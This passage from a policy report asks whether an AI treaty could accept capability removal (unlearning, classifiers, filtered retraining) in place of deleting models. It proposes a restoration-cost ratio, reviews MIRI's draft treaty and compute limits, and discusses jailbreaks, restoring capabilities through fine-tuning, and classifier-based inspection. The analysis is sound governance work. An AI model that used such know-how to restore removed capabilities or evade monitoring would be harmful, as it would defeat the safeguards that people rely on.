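The government lifted the order in two steps. On 26 June Lutnick wrote that "appropriate safeguards are in place to permit certain trusted partners" to use Mythos 5, and more than 100 American institutions regained access. The letter did not mention Fable 5. On 30 June he withdrew the controls on both models, 18 days after imposing them, and Fable 5 was publicly available again the next day.

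Meanwhile, Anthropic had trained a new classifier to recognise the technique in the Amazon report. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the classifier blocked the technique in more than 99% of cases. It also blocked more harmless requests during ordinary coding, and these went to the older Opus 4.8 instead. Testers at the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation examined the old and new safeguards and, in Anthropic's words, agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong".

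Lutnick's letter of 30 June also recorded three commitments, according to the law firm Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026). Anthropic would look for security risks and address them, work with the government on standards for releasing models, and report malicious activity. The company separately promised to give officials early access to its most advanced models and their safeguards, along with staff and computing power for testing. The Commerce Department reserved the right to reimpose the licence requirement if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments.

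The government accepted safeguards for Fable 5 and a restricted list of users for Mythos 5. It did not ask Anthropic to remove the hacking ability from either model's weights. Neither remedy would satisfy a possession ban, because Anthropic still has the weights and can switch the classifier off.

The settlement left the standard unclear. Spencer Fane notes that the letter gave no criteria for reimposing controls and no right to a hearing or an appeal. In August, five U.S. senators asked the administration how it would distinguish isolated jailbreaks and fixable weaknesses from capabilities that create an unacceptable risk. They also asked whether independent experts could take part in testing and how a company could challenge a decision.

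Anthropic is working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others on a scoring system for jailbreaks. In the current draft, a jailbreak's score depends on how far it takes the user beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much work is needed to turn it into a real attack, and how easily others could find it. The first two criteria would also help in judging a capability that someone had restored in an altered model. Ease of discovery would matter much less, since a holder of the weights does not need to find a jailbreak.

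### Regulators and treaty partners

The Commerce Department could accept an imperfect remedy because it could take the models offline again within hours. Everalbum's managers risked prosecution if they lied about deleting their models. A treaty party has no such power over another party. It can complain, suspend its own obligations or impose sanctions, as states did in the disputes over converted weapons, but it cannot expect a foreign company to obey its orders the same day. A treaty party would therefore want much better evidence before agreeing that a model had been made safe.

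A regulator also has to satisfy only itself. The officials who lifted the June order relied on tests by their own government and on private discussions with the company. The Chinese government, for example, would have little reason to accept their conclusion about an American model, and American officials would be just as doubtful of a Chinese ministry's clearance of a Chinese one. Under the June order, Anthropic would have needed a licence to show the models to a foreign inspector. A treaty would require governments to admit experts from the countries they were trying to keep away from the technology.

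Domestic enforcement works best when the government wants the company to comply. If the government wants to keep the dangerous capability, perhaps for its armed forces, it can decline to investigate or prosecute, and the company's sworn statement then gives other states very little assurance. The FTC's methods that do not depend on the threat of prosecution are still worth borrowing. They include a fixed deadline, a declared list of anything kept as evidence, interviews with employees and many years of monitoring.

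If a treaty used the Everalbum order's wording to ban every model developed "in whole or in part" from a prohibited one, the ban would cover backups, fine-tuned versions and renamed copies. It would also cover the altered model that the company hoped to keep, so a treaty that accepted capability removal as a remedy would have to exempt that model explicitly and specify the tests it must pass to qualify.

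## On what terms could a treaty accept removal?

Most treatments make a dangerous capability at least a little harder to use, but nobody has shown that any treatment can erase it from a leading model. Diplomats drafting a treaty that accepted removal would therefore have to decide how much difficulty is enough. They could start with the first of the four treaty tests, which requires that rearming from the converted item be no easier than rearming from an ordinary, permitted one.

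### A restoration ratio

Researchers who study unlearning already make comparisons of this kind. One of their measures is the Anamnesis Index, after the Greek word for recollection. A survey, *Machine Unlearning for Traditional Models and Large Language Models* (2024), gives a formula that amounts to

index = r(unlearned model) / r(retrained model),

where r is the number of passes through the forgotten data that a model needs to come within a set margin of the original model's accuracy. According to another survey, *Machine Unlearning* (2024), a value near 1 indicates that the unlearning worked, and a value far below 1 suggests that information remains in the model.

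A state that was thinking of rearming would care about money and time, not passes through a dataset. The restoration ratio therefore uses cost:

R = cost of restoring the capability in the treated model / cost of teaching it to a comparable model that never had it.

This report introduces this ratio to quantify the first test; no treaty or laboratory uses it. Each cost is for the cheapest known way to bring the model up to the original's performance. If R is 1 or more, the treated model gives its holder no head start. If R is 0.01, the holder can restore the capability for a hundredth of what it would cost someone with an ordinary model.

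Suppose the company in the earlier example spent $300 million training its model, and its engineers try two treatments on separate copies. All the figures in the table are invented.

| Starting point | Cost of getting the capability | Ratio to the filtered model | Ratio to training from scratch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model after ordinary unlearning | $2,000 | 0.01 | 0.000007 |
| Model after a more durable treatment | $180,000 | 0.9 | 0.0006 |
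| Similar model trained on filtered data | $200,000 | 1 | 0.0007 |
| No model at all | $300 million | 1,500 | 1 |

Ordinary unlearning fails whether it is compared with a filtered model or with training from scratch. The durable treatment nearly passes the comparison with a filtered model, and inspectors might accept 0.9 as close enough, given how uncertain such measurements are. Compared with training from scratch, it falls short by a factor of more than 1,600.

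The Chemical Weapons Convention compares a converted plant with an ordinary factory, and the closest equivalent to that factory is the filtered model. A treaty that used training from scratch as the comparator would rule out every general-purpose model, since even the filtered model scores only 0.0007 against it. A government that insisted on that comparator would in effect be asking for deletion.

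States in the treaty might have good reason to compare removal with deletion. A company that deletes its model must spend $300 million to regain the capability, while one that applies the durable removal treatment must spend $180,000. The difference shows how much other states give up when they accept removal instead of deletion.

### Cheap ordinary models

A ratio doesn't show how large either cost is. If someone could teach the capability to an ordinary filtered model for $2,000, the model that had ordinary unlearning would score 1 and pass, though its capability would be no harder to restore than before.

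The Convention's comparison with an ordinary factory is useful because such a factory is hard to turn into a weapons plant. Its owner would need equipment and time, and inspectors visit ordinary factories too. But fine-tuning an ordinary model takes hours or days, and no international body inspects such models. If it is easy to give ordinary models the dangerous capability, a ratio of 1 shows only that the treated model is as dangerous as many others.

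The ratio can improve while the danger grows, because a more capable ordinary model may learn the same subject faster. If this cut the cost of teaching an ordinary model from $200,000 to $20,000, the ratio for the durable treatment would rise from 0.9 to 9, although the treated model had not changed.

A treaty would therefore need to set a minimum cost or time for restoration as well as a ratio. It would have to base that minimum on how long other states need to notice and respond. If ordinary models fell below the minimum, stricter rules for treated models would not help much. The treaty would also have to control the hazardous documents or the fine-tuning of ordinary models.

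### Measuring the two costs

Some experiments come close to measuring such a ratio. Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, trained a small language model on English and Korean, and a second on English alone. They then trained the bilingual model to imitate the English-only model's outputs until the two behaved almost identically. When they fine-tuned both on Korean for 500 steps, the formerly bilingual model learned it much faster at every learning rate they tried.

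The team also trained a randomly initialised network to imitate the English-only model, and it learned Korean about as fast as that model did. The pattern was the same in an arithmetic version of the experiment, where the models were meant to keep addition and subtraction but lose multiplication and division. Models that behave nearly identically can therefore have very different restoration ratios, one far below 1 and another close to 1.

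The result also depends on what the model has to forget. *UNO* (2025) made image generators unlearn a category of pictures, then tried to bring it back with 50 training updates. With handwritten digits, the treated models produced fewer of the forgotten images than a model retrained without them. With celebrity faces, every treated model recovered more of the forgotten images than the retrained one. A treaty body that certified a removal method on one subject could not assume that it works on another.

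The same researchers skipped a larger image collection because training the comparison model from scratch would have cost too much. Cost would also be a serious difficulty for a leading language model. The company in the example would have to spend roughly $300 million training a filtered model of the same size to measure the ratio exactly, but it could then simply keep that model and delete the original. Inspectors would probably have to estimate the second cost from smaller models.

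Researchers have not agreed on a unit for measuring relearning either. *Efficient Unlearning through Maximizing Relearning Convergence Delay* (2026) criticises earlier studies for timing relearning in seconds, which reveals little about how the learning proceeds, and proposes a measure based on how training converges. Each government would have reason to favour the unit that made its own models look safest.

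Both figures are also upper limits, because somebody may later find a more efficient method. Inspectors who looked hard for an efficient way to restore the treated model, but not for one to teach the filtered model, would get a ratio that was too low, and the opposite mistake would make it too high. They would have to put similar effort into both searches, and rescale the weights of both models in case either had been learning unnaturally slowly.

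Published results don't yet give a reliable value for this ratio in large models. Capabilities removed by the best unlearning methods have come back within dozens of training steps, while the filtered Deep Ignorance models still lagged behind after about 10,000. Those figures imply a ratio of around 0.01 or lower, but the models and tests aren't comparable. The later rescaling experiment also gives some reason to doubt the 10,000-step figure.

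### The holder as the restorer

Most of this research assumes an attacker with little computing power who has downloaded an open-weight model. Under a treaty, the party to worry about is the holder that carried out the removal. It has the chips, the forget set and the engineers who know what they changed.

These advantages affect the ratio as well as the cost. Suppose that restoring the durably treated model and teaching the filtered model each require $150,000 for collecting hazardous papers and paying experts to judge them. An outsider would spend $180,000 on restoring the first or $200,000 on teaching the second, a ratio of 0.9. The company has already done the collecting and judging, so its remaining costs are $30,000 and $50,000, a ratio of 0.6. Because an expense that appears in both costs pulls the ratio towards 1, a treaty should use the ratio calculated from the holder's costs.

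Scher and Thiergart discuss another safeguard, training models to refuse to help anyone break an international agreement. They note that work on protecting open-weight models from harmful fine-tuning mostly assumes attackers with less than 1% of the computing resources used in the original training. Countries checking compliance with a treaty would have to consider attackers willing to use more than 100%, if they could do so in secret.

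In the example, 1% of the training cost is $3 million, nearly 17 times what an outsider would need to restore the durably treated model. With 100%, the holder could ignore the treated model and train a new one that had the capability from the start, which no removal method can prevent.

Scher and Thiergart add that 1% may still be a relevant target because the holder has to stay hidden. A training run that costs $300 million occupies thousands of chips for weeks, and inspectors who track chips have a fair chance of noticing it. If inspection could limit the holder to $3 million of secret work, a treatment that cost more to reverse would be a real obstacle. But $3 million is 15 times the cost of arming the filtered model in the table, so that model wouldn't stop a holder with that budget. A treatment that could would have to go far beyond the first treaty test.

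Some proposed controls on training would not stop anyone from restoring a removed capability. Scher and Thiergart suggest dividing chips into groups of perhaps 128 and restricting the data that flows between groups. Customers could still use models, but a large training run might take 100 times as long. One group would have more than enough chips to restore a capability, since even the long attack on the filtered Deep Ignorance models needed only two.

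### Existing weights in draft treaties

Miotti noted in 2023 that few people had drafted a complete AI treaty, and presented a draft that borrows principles from the Chemical Weapons Convention and the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. The draft's general obligation to prohibit possession of dangerous systems requires a decision about what happens to systems that already exist.

The fullest draft comes from MIRI. None of the fifteen articles of *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* requires a state to delete existing weights or remove a capability from them. The draft's main purpose is to stop anyone from training much more capable models, under a coalition led by the United States and China. It sets limits in floating-point operations, the individual arithmetic steps that chips perform:

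| Activity | Limit in operations |
|---|---|
| Training a new model | banned above 10²⁴ |
| Further training of a model that predates the agreement | banned above 10²³ |
| Training of either kind | needs advance approval and monitoring above 10²² |

People could keep using older models. By mid-2025, developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10²⁴ operations, and had released the weights of many of them. The drafters think it isn't feasible to stop people from using those models, but that large changes to them can feasibly be prevented.

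The draft is much stricter about chips than about weights. Owners must treat even a broken chip as a working one until officials certify its destruction, and they may not salvage its parts without permission.

This difference arises because the draft is meant to get governments to stop before anyone has trained a dangerous system. Its authors accept that such a system would require controls on its use as well as on training. In *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, a talk about an earlier version, Scher (2025) said that a ban on training alone was suitable because, to his knowledge, nobody had trained a dangerous model. If someone had, he said, the line would have to be drawn elsewhere. Less than a year later, American officials judged two of Anthropic's models dangerous enough to restrict.

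The compute limits in MIRI's draft would not catch training that restores a removed capability. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six operations per weight for each token. The attack on the filtered Deep Ignorance models, which have 6.9 billion weights, used 305 million tokens and therefore took about 1.3 × 10¹⁹ operations. The level at which monitoring begins is nearly 800 times higher. For the same attack on a model the size of Llama 3 405B, it would still be about 13 times higher.

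The most thorough kind of removal, by contrast, would break the limits. Lee and colleagues' UNDO scrambles a treated model's weights before distillation by setting

new weights = (1 − α) × treated weights + α × β × noise,

where β sets the strength of the noise and α sets how much of the old model to destroy. At its strongest setting, in tests on small models, UNDO used 60 to 80% of the computation that full retraining would take. MIRI's draft puts the training of DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in 2025, at about 4 × 10²⁴ operations. Treating it this way would take at least 2.4 × 10²⁴, or 24 times the limit for older models.

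MIRI's draft would let a holder apply and reverse the fragile methods without telling anyone, but would forbid the durable one unless officials made an exception. That is acceptable in a treaty meant to stop progress towards superintelligence, but a possession ban could not simply adopt the same limits.

### Deletion only

The Chemical Weapons Convention normally requires the destruction of production plants as well as weapons. Because a removed capability is easy to restore, there is a strong argument for likewise requiring that models be deleted. Diplomats would then not have to agree on a comparator, a test score or a number of training steps, and they would avoid disputes like the one over converted American bombers and submarines.

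A holder that had deleted every copy of the model could regain the capability only by training another one, which is the activity a chip-tracking system can detect most easily. Doing so would cost hundreds of millions of dollars instead of thousands. More important for other governments, the training would take weeks or months, and they might detect it while it was under way.

Governments have given up expensive assets when their rivals did the same. MIRI's researchers cite the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which listed by name dozens of large warships that the United States and other naval powers had to scrap. However, a model file is easier to hide than a warship, and requiring removal would take a useful tool from doctors and programmers who had done nothing wrong.

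### Removal as an interim step

A treaty could accept removal for a time but eventually require deletion. The Convention took a similar approach to temporarily converted plants, which it compared with closed weapons plants.

The equivalent comparison would be with the original model, locked in sealed storage. Using a sealed model only requires breaking the seal and loading the file, so even a modest removal method might meet this standard. In the meantime, customers who could only send requests to the model would find it harder to get dangerous help. The doctors would keep a working tool while the company trained a replacement, and the company's own staff could not restore the capability by accident and then claim that the rules allowed it.

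Interim arrangements tend to last, though. A delay like the American one in destroying chemical weapons would be more dangerous with a treated model, because the holder could restore the capability at any time before the model was deleted.

A treaty like MIRI's would slow the arrival of better models, so old ones would keep their value for longer. Their owners would then have more reason to seek extensions to the deletion deadline, which they might not fight hard for if the models would soon be obsolete. The original agreement should therefore set the deletion date, and postponing it should require the consent of the states that feared the model.

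### Closed weights under inspection

If removal is easy to reverse, a treaty could try to restrict attempts to reverse it. It could require the company to keep the treated weights in one data centre, give inspectors continuous access to it, and get their approval before training the model further. The company would then need to evade the inspectors as well as undo the treatment. The Convention relies on the same combination for converted plants.

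Inspectors could also monitor what people do with the model. Scher and Thiergart describe an arrangement in which one country writes a classifier that checks requests and answers for forbidden content, and another country has to run it. The classifier would report only whether each exchange was permitted. They estimate that running it could add less than 10% to the cost of running the model. The classifier wouldn't have to catch every violation, because a serious weapons effort would probably involve many requests and being caught even once would have grave consequences.

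The two countries would still have to define forbidden content. A rule against all cybersecurity questions is fairly easy to enforce, but it would make the model useless to many programmers. A rule against only offensive hacking requires a much better classifier. People would also have to examine the flagged exchanges without exposing the company's or its customers' secrets. None of this could work for an open-weight model.

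The standard for removal would have to change as researchers found better ways to restore capabilities. According to *Lessons from the Chemical Weapons Convention Negotiations and Implementation*, the Convention's negotiators expected science to advance and included a simplified procedure for moving chemicals between control lists. A model treaty could use a similar procedure to raise the required minimum cost of restoring a capability. The Convention's general reviews have been less reliable, since the 2018 and 2023 conferences both ended without an agreed final declaration, largely because of disputes over Syria.

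The greatest risk is that the holder's government expels the inspectors, as North Korea did. To prepare for this, MIRI's draft would require a withdrawing state to give twelve months' notice and, under supervision, either hand over its large groups of AI chips or make them permanently unusable. A treaty that accepted removal could also require the state to delete its treated models first.

A government that had decided to cheat might ignore all of this, so the drafters mention stronger options, including switches that would let the United States and China permanently disable each other's chips. Without such an option, other states might have only hours between the inspectors leaving and the capability returning.

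### A filtered replacement

The holder could instead delete the old model and train a new one on filtered data. If the filter worked, the new model would be the comparator itself, so its restoration ratio would be 1 by definition. Inspectors would not have to search old weights for hidden knowledge, but they would still have to check the training data. The doctors and programmers would get a general-purpose model back, and the company might lose less quality than it would by damaging a finished model.

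UNDO might use 20 to 40% less compute than repeating pre-training, if results from small models carry over to large ones. Its developers report that it needs labels for only 0.01% of the training data, whereas filtering requires sorting all of it.

The danger for other governments is that a developer allowed to train a replacement could train a more capable model. Training methods improve, so this could happen even if the new model took no more computation to train than the old one. MIRI's draft would ban such a run if it exceeded 10²⁴ operations, although its technical body could approve exceptions for purposes such as medical technology, unless the United States or China vetoed them. A treaty that relied on replacement would need to limit the new model's general ability, or at least restrict how its developers trained it.

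Replacement also does not solve the problem of ordinary models that are cheap to arm. A filtered model meets the first test however little it costs to arm, so the treaty would still need to set a minimum cost of arming and require some form of later inspection.

### What scientists remember

Some supporters of removal might argue that all four positions ask too much of a model. No disarmament treaty has erased scientists' knowledge. Chemists who made nerve agent kept their knowledge after the Chemical Weapons Convention took effect, and physicists who design warheads would keep theirs if every warhead disappeared. If it is acceptable for people to keep such knowledge, it should be acceptable for traces of it to remain in a model's weights.

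Governments have mostly managed dangerous knowledge by giving the scientists who hold it other work. A 1992 American law offered up to 750 visas to former Soviet scientists with expertise in weapons and other advanced technology. The International Science and Technology Center, founded in 1994, supported former Soviet nuclear researchers in peaceful work. MIRI's researchers cite both programmes as precedents. Their own draft would have officials interview AI researchers and keep track of where they work, but it wouldn't ban them from having the knowledge.

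The comparison has some merit. Even a restored model can't grow a pathogen, and a novice who uses one still needs a laboratory and materials. Requiring complete removal of the knowledge would also be stricter than the Convention's standard for converted plants, whose owners may keep the buildings and employ the same chemists.

But one scientist can help only a few colleagues, takes years to train, and may refuse to take part or report the project to the authorities. A company can run thousands of copies of a restored model day and night, and fine-tuning can remove its refusals. Copies used for hacking may not even need a laboratory.

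The argument would also remove the reason for a possession ban. If a model may keep dangerous knowledge because scientists do, the company could keep the original model too. The argument is still a reason not to require that every trace of the knowledge be gone, but it does not support accepting a model whose dangerous capability the holder can restore in an afternoon.

### Valuable models and reluctant states

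A more practical argument is that states with valuable general models would refuse to join a treaty that made them delete them. A ban without the United States and China would leave out most of the leading models. The Non-Proliferation Treaty offered countries without nuclear weapons access to peaceful nuclear technology in return, and nearly every country joined. MIRI's draft uses a similar incentive. It allows members to keep running AI chips under supervision and denies chips to states that don't join.

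A government that agreed to deletion would have to impose large losses on rich and influential companies. In his talk, Scher compared AI with the chemicals that damaged the ozone layer, which governments agreed to phase out under the Montreal Protocol of 1987. Those chemicals had a market of about $10 billion, while the chip company Nvidia alone had a stock market value of about $4 trillion. This exaggerates the gap because it compares annual sales with a company's value, but AI is clearly a much bigger industry. Scher also noted that private companies develop most AI, whereas governments own nuclear weapons.

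These facts are a good reason to ease the burden of compliance, but a weaker reason to accept removal as permanent. Governments could allow time for a replacement, share the cost of training it, or compensate the owners. MIRI's researchers, writing about chips, point out that American law already lets the government take private property for public use if it pays for it.

What a state would accept also depends on which of the model's capabilities it wants to keep. A state that wants a tool for doctors and programmers may be satisfied with a filtered replacement. But if it wants the dangerous capability for its armed forces, real removal would be no more attractive than deletion, and it would join the treaty only if it could secretly reverse the removal.

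Other governments would know this too. A lenient rule might bring in one country with a valuable model but drive away its rivals, who would have to trust it not to restore the capability. The rivals might still join if inspectors could watch the treated model closely, or if each side kept a similar model and had equal reason to fear the other's. In the second case, however, the treaty would manage a balance between armed states, because each could restore the banned capability within days.
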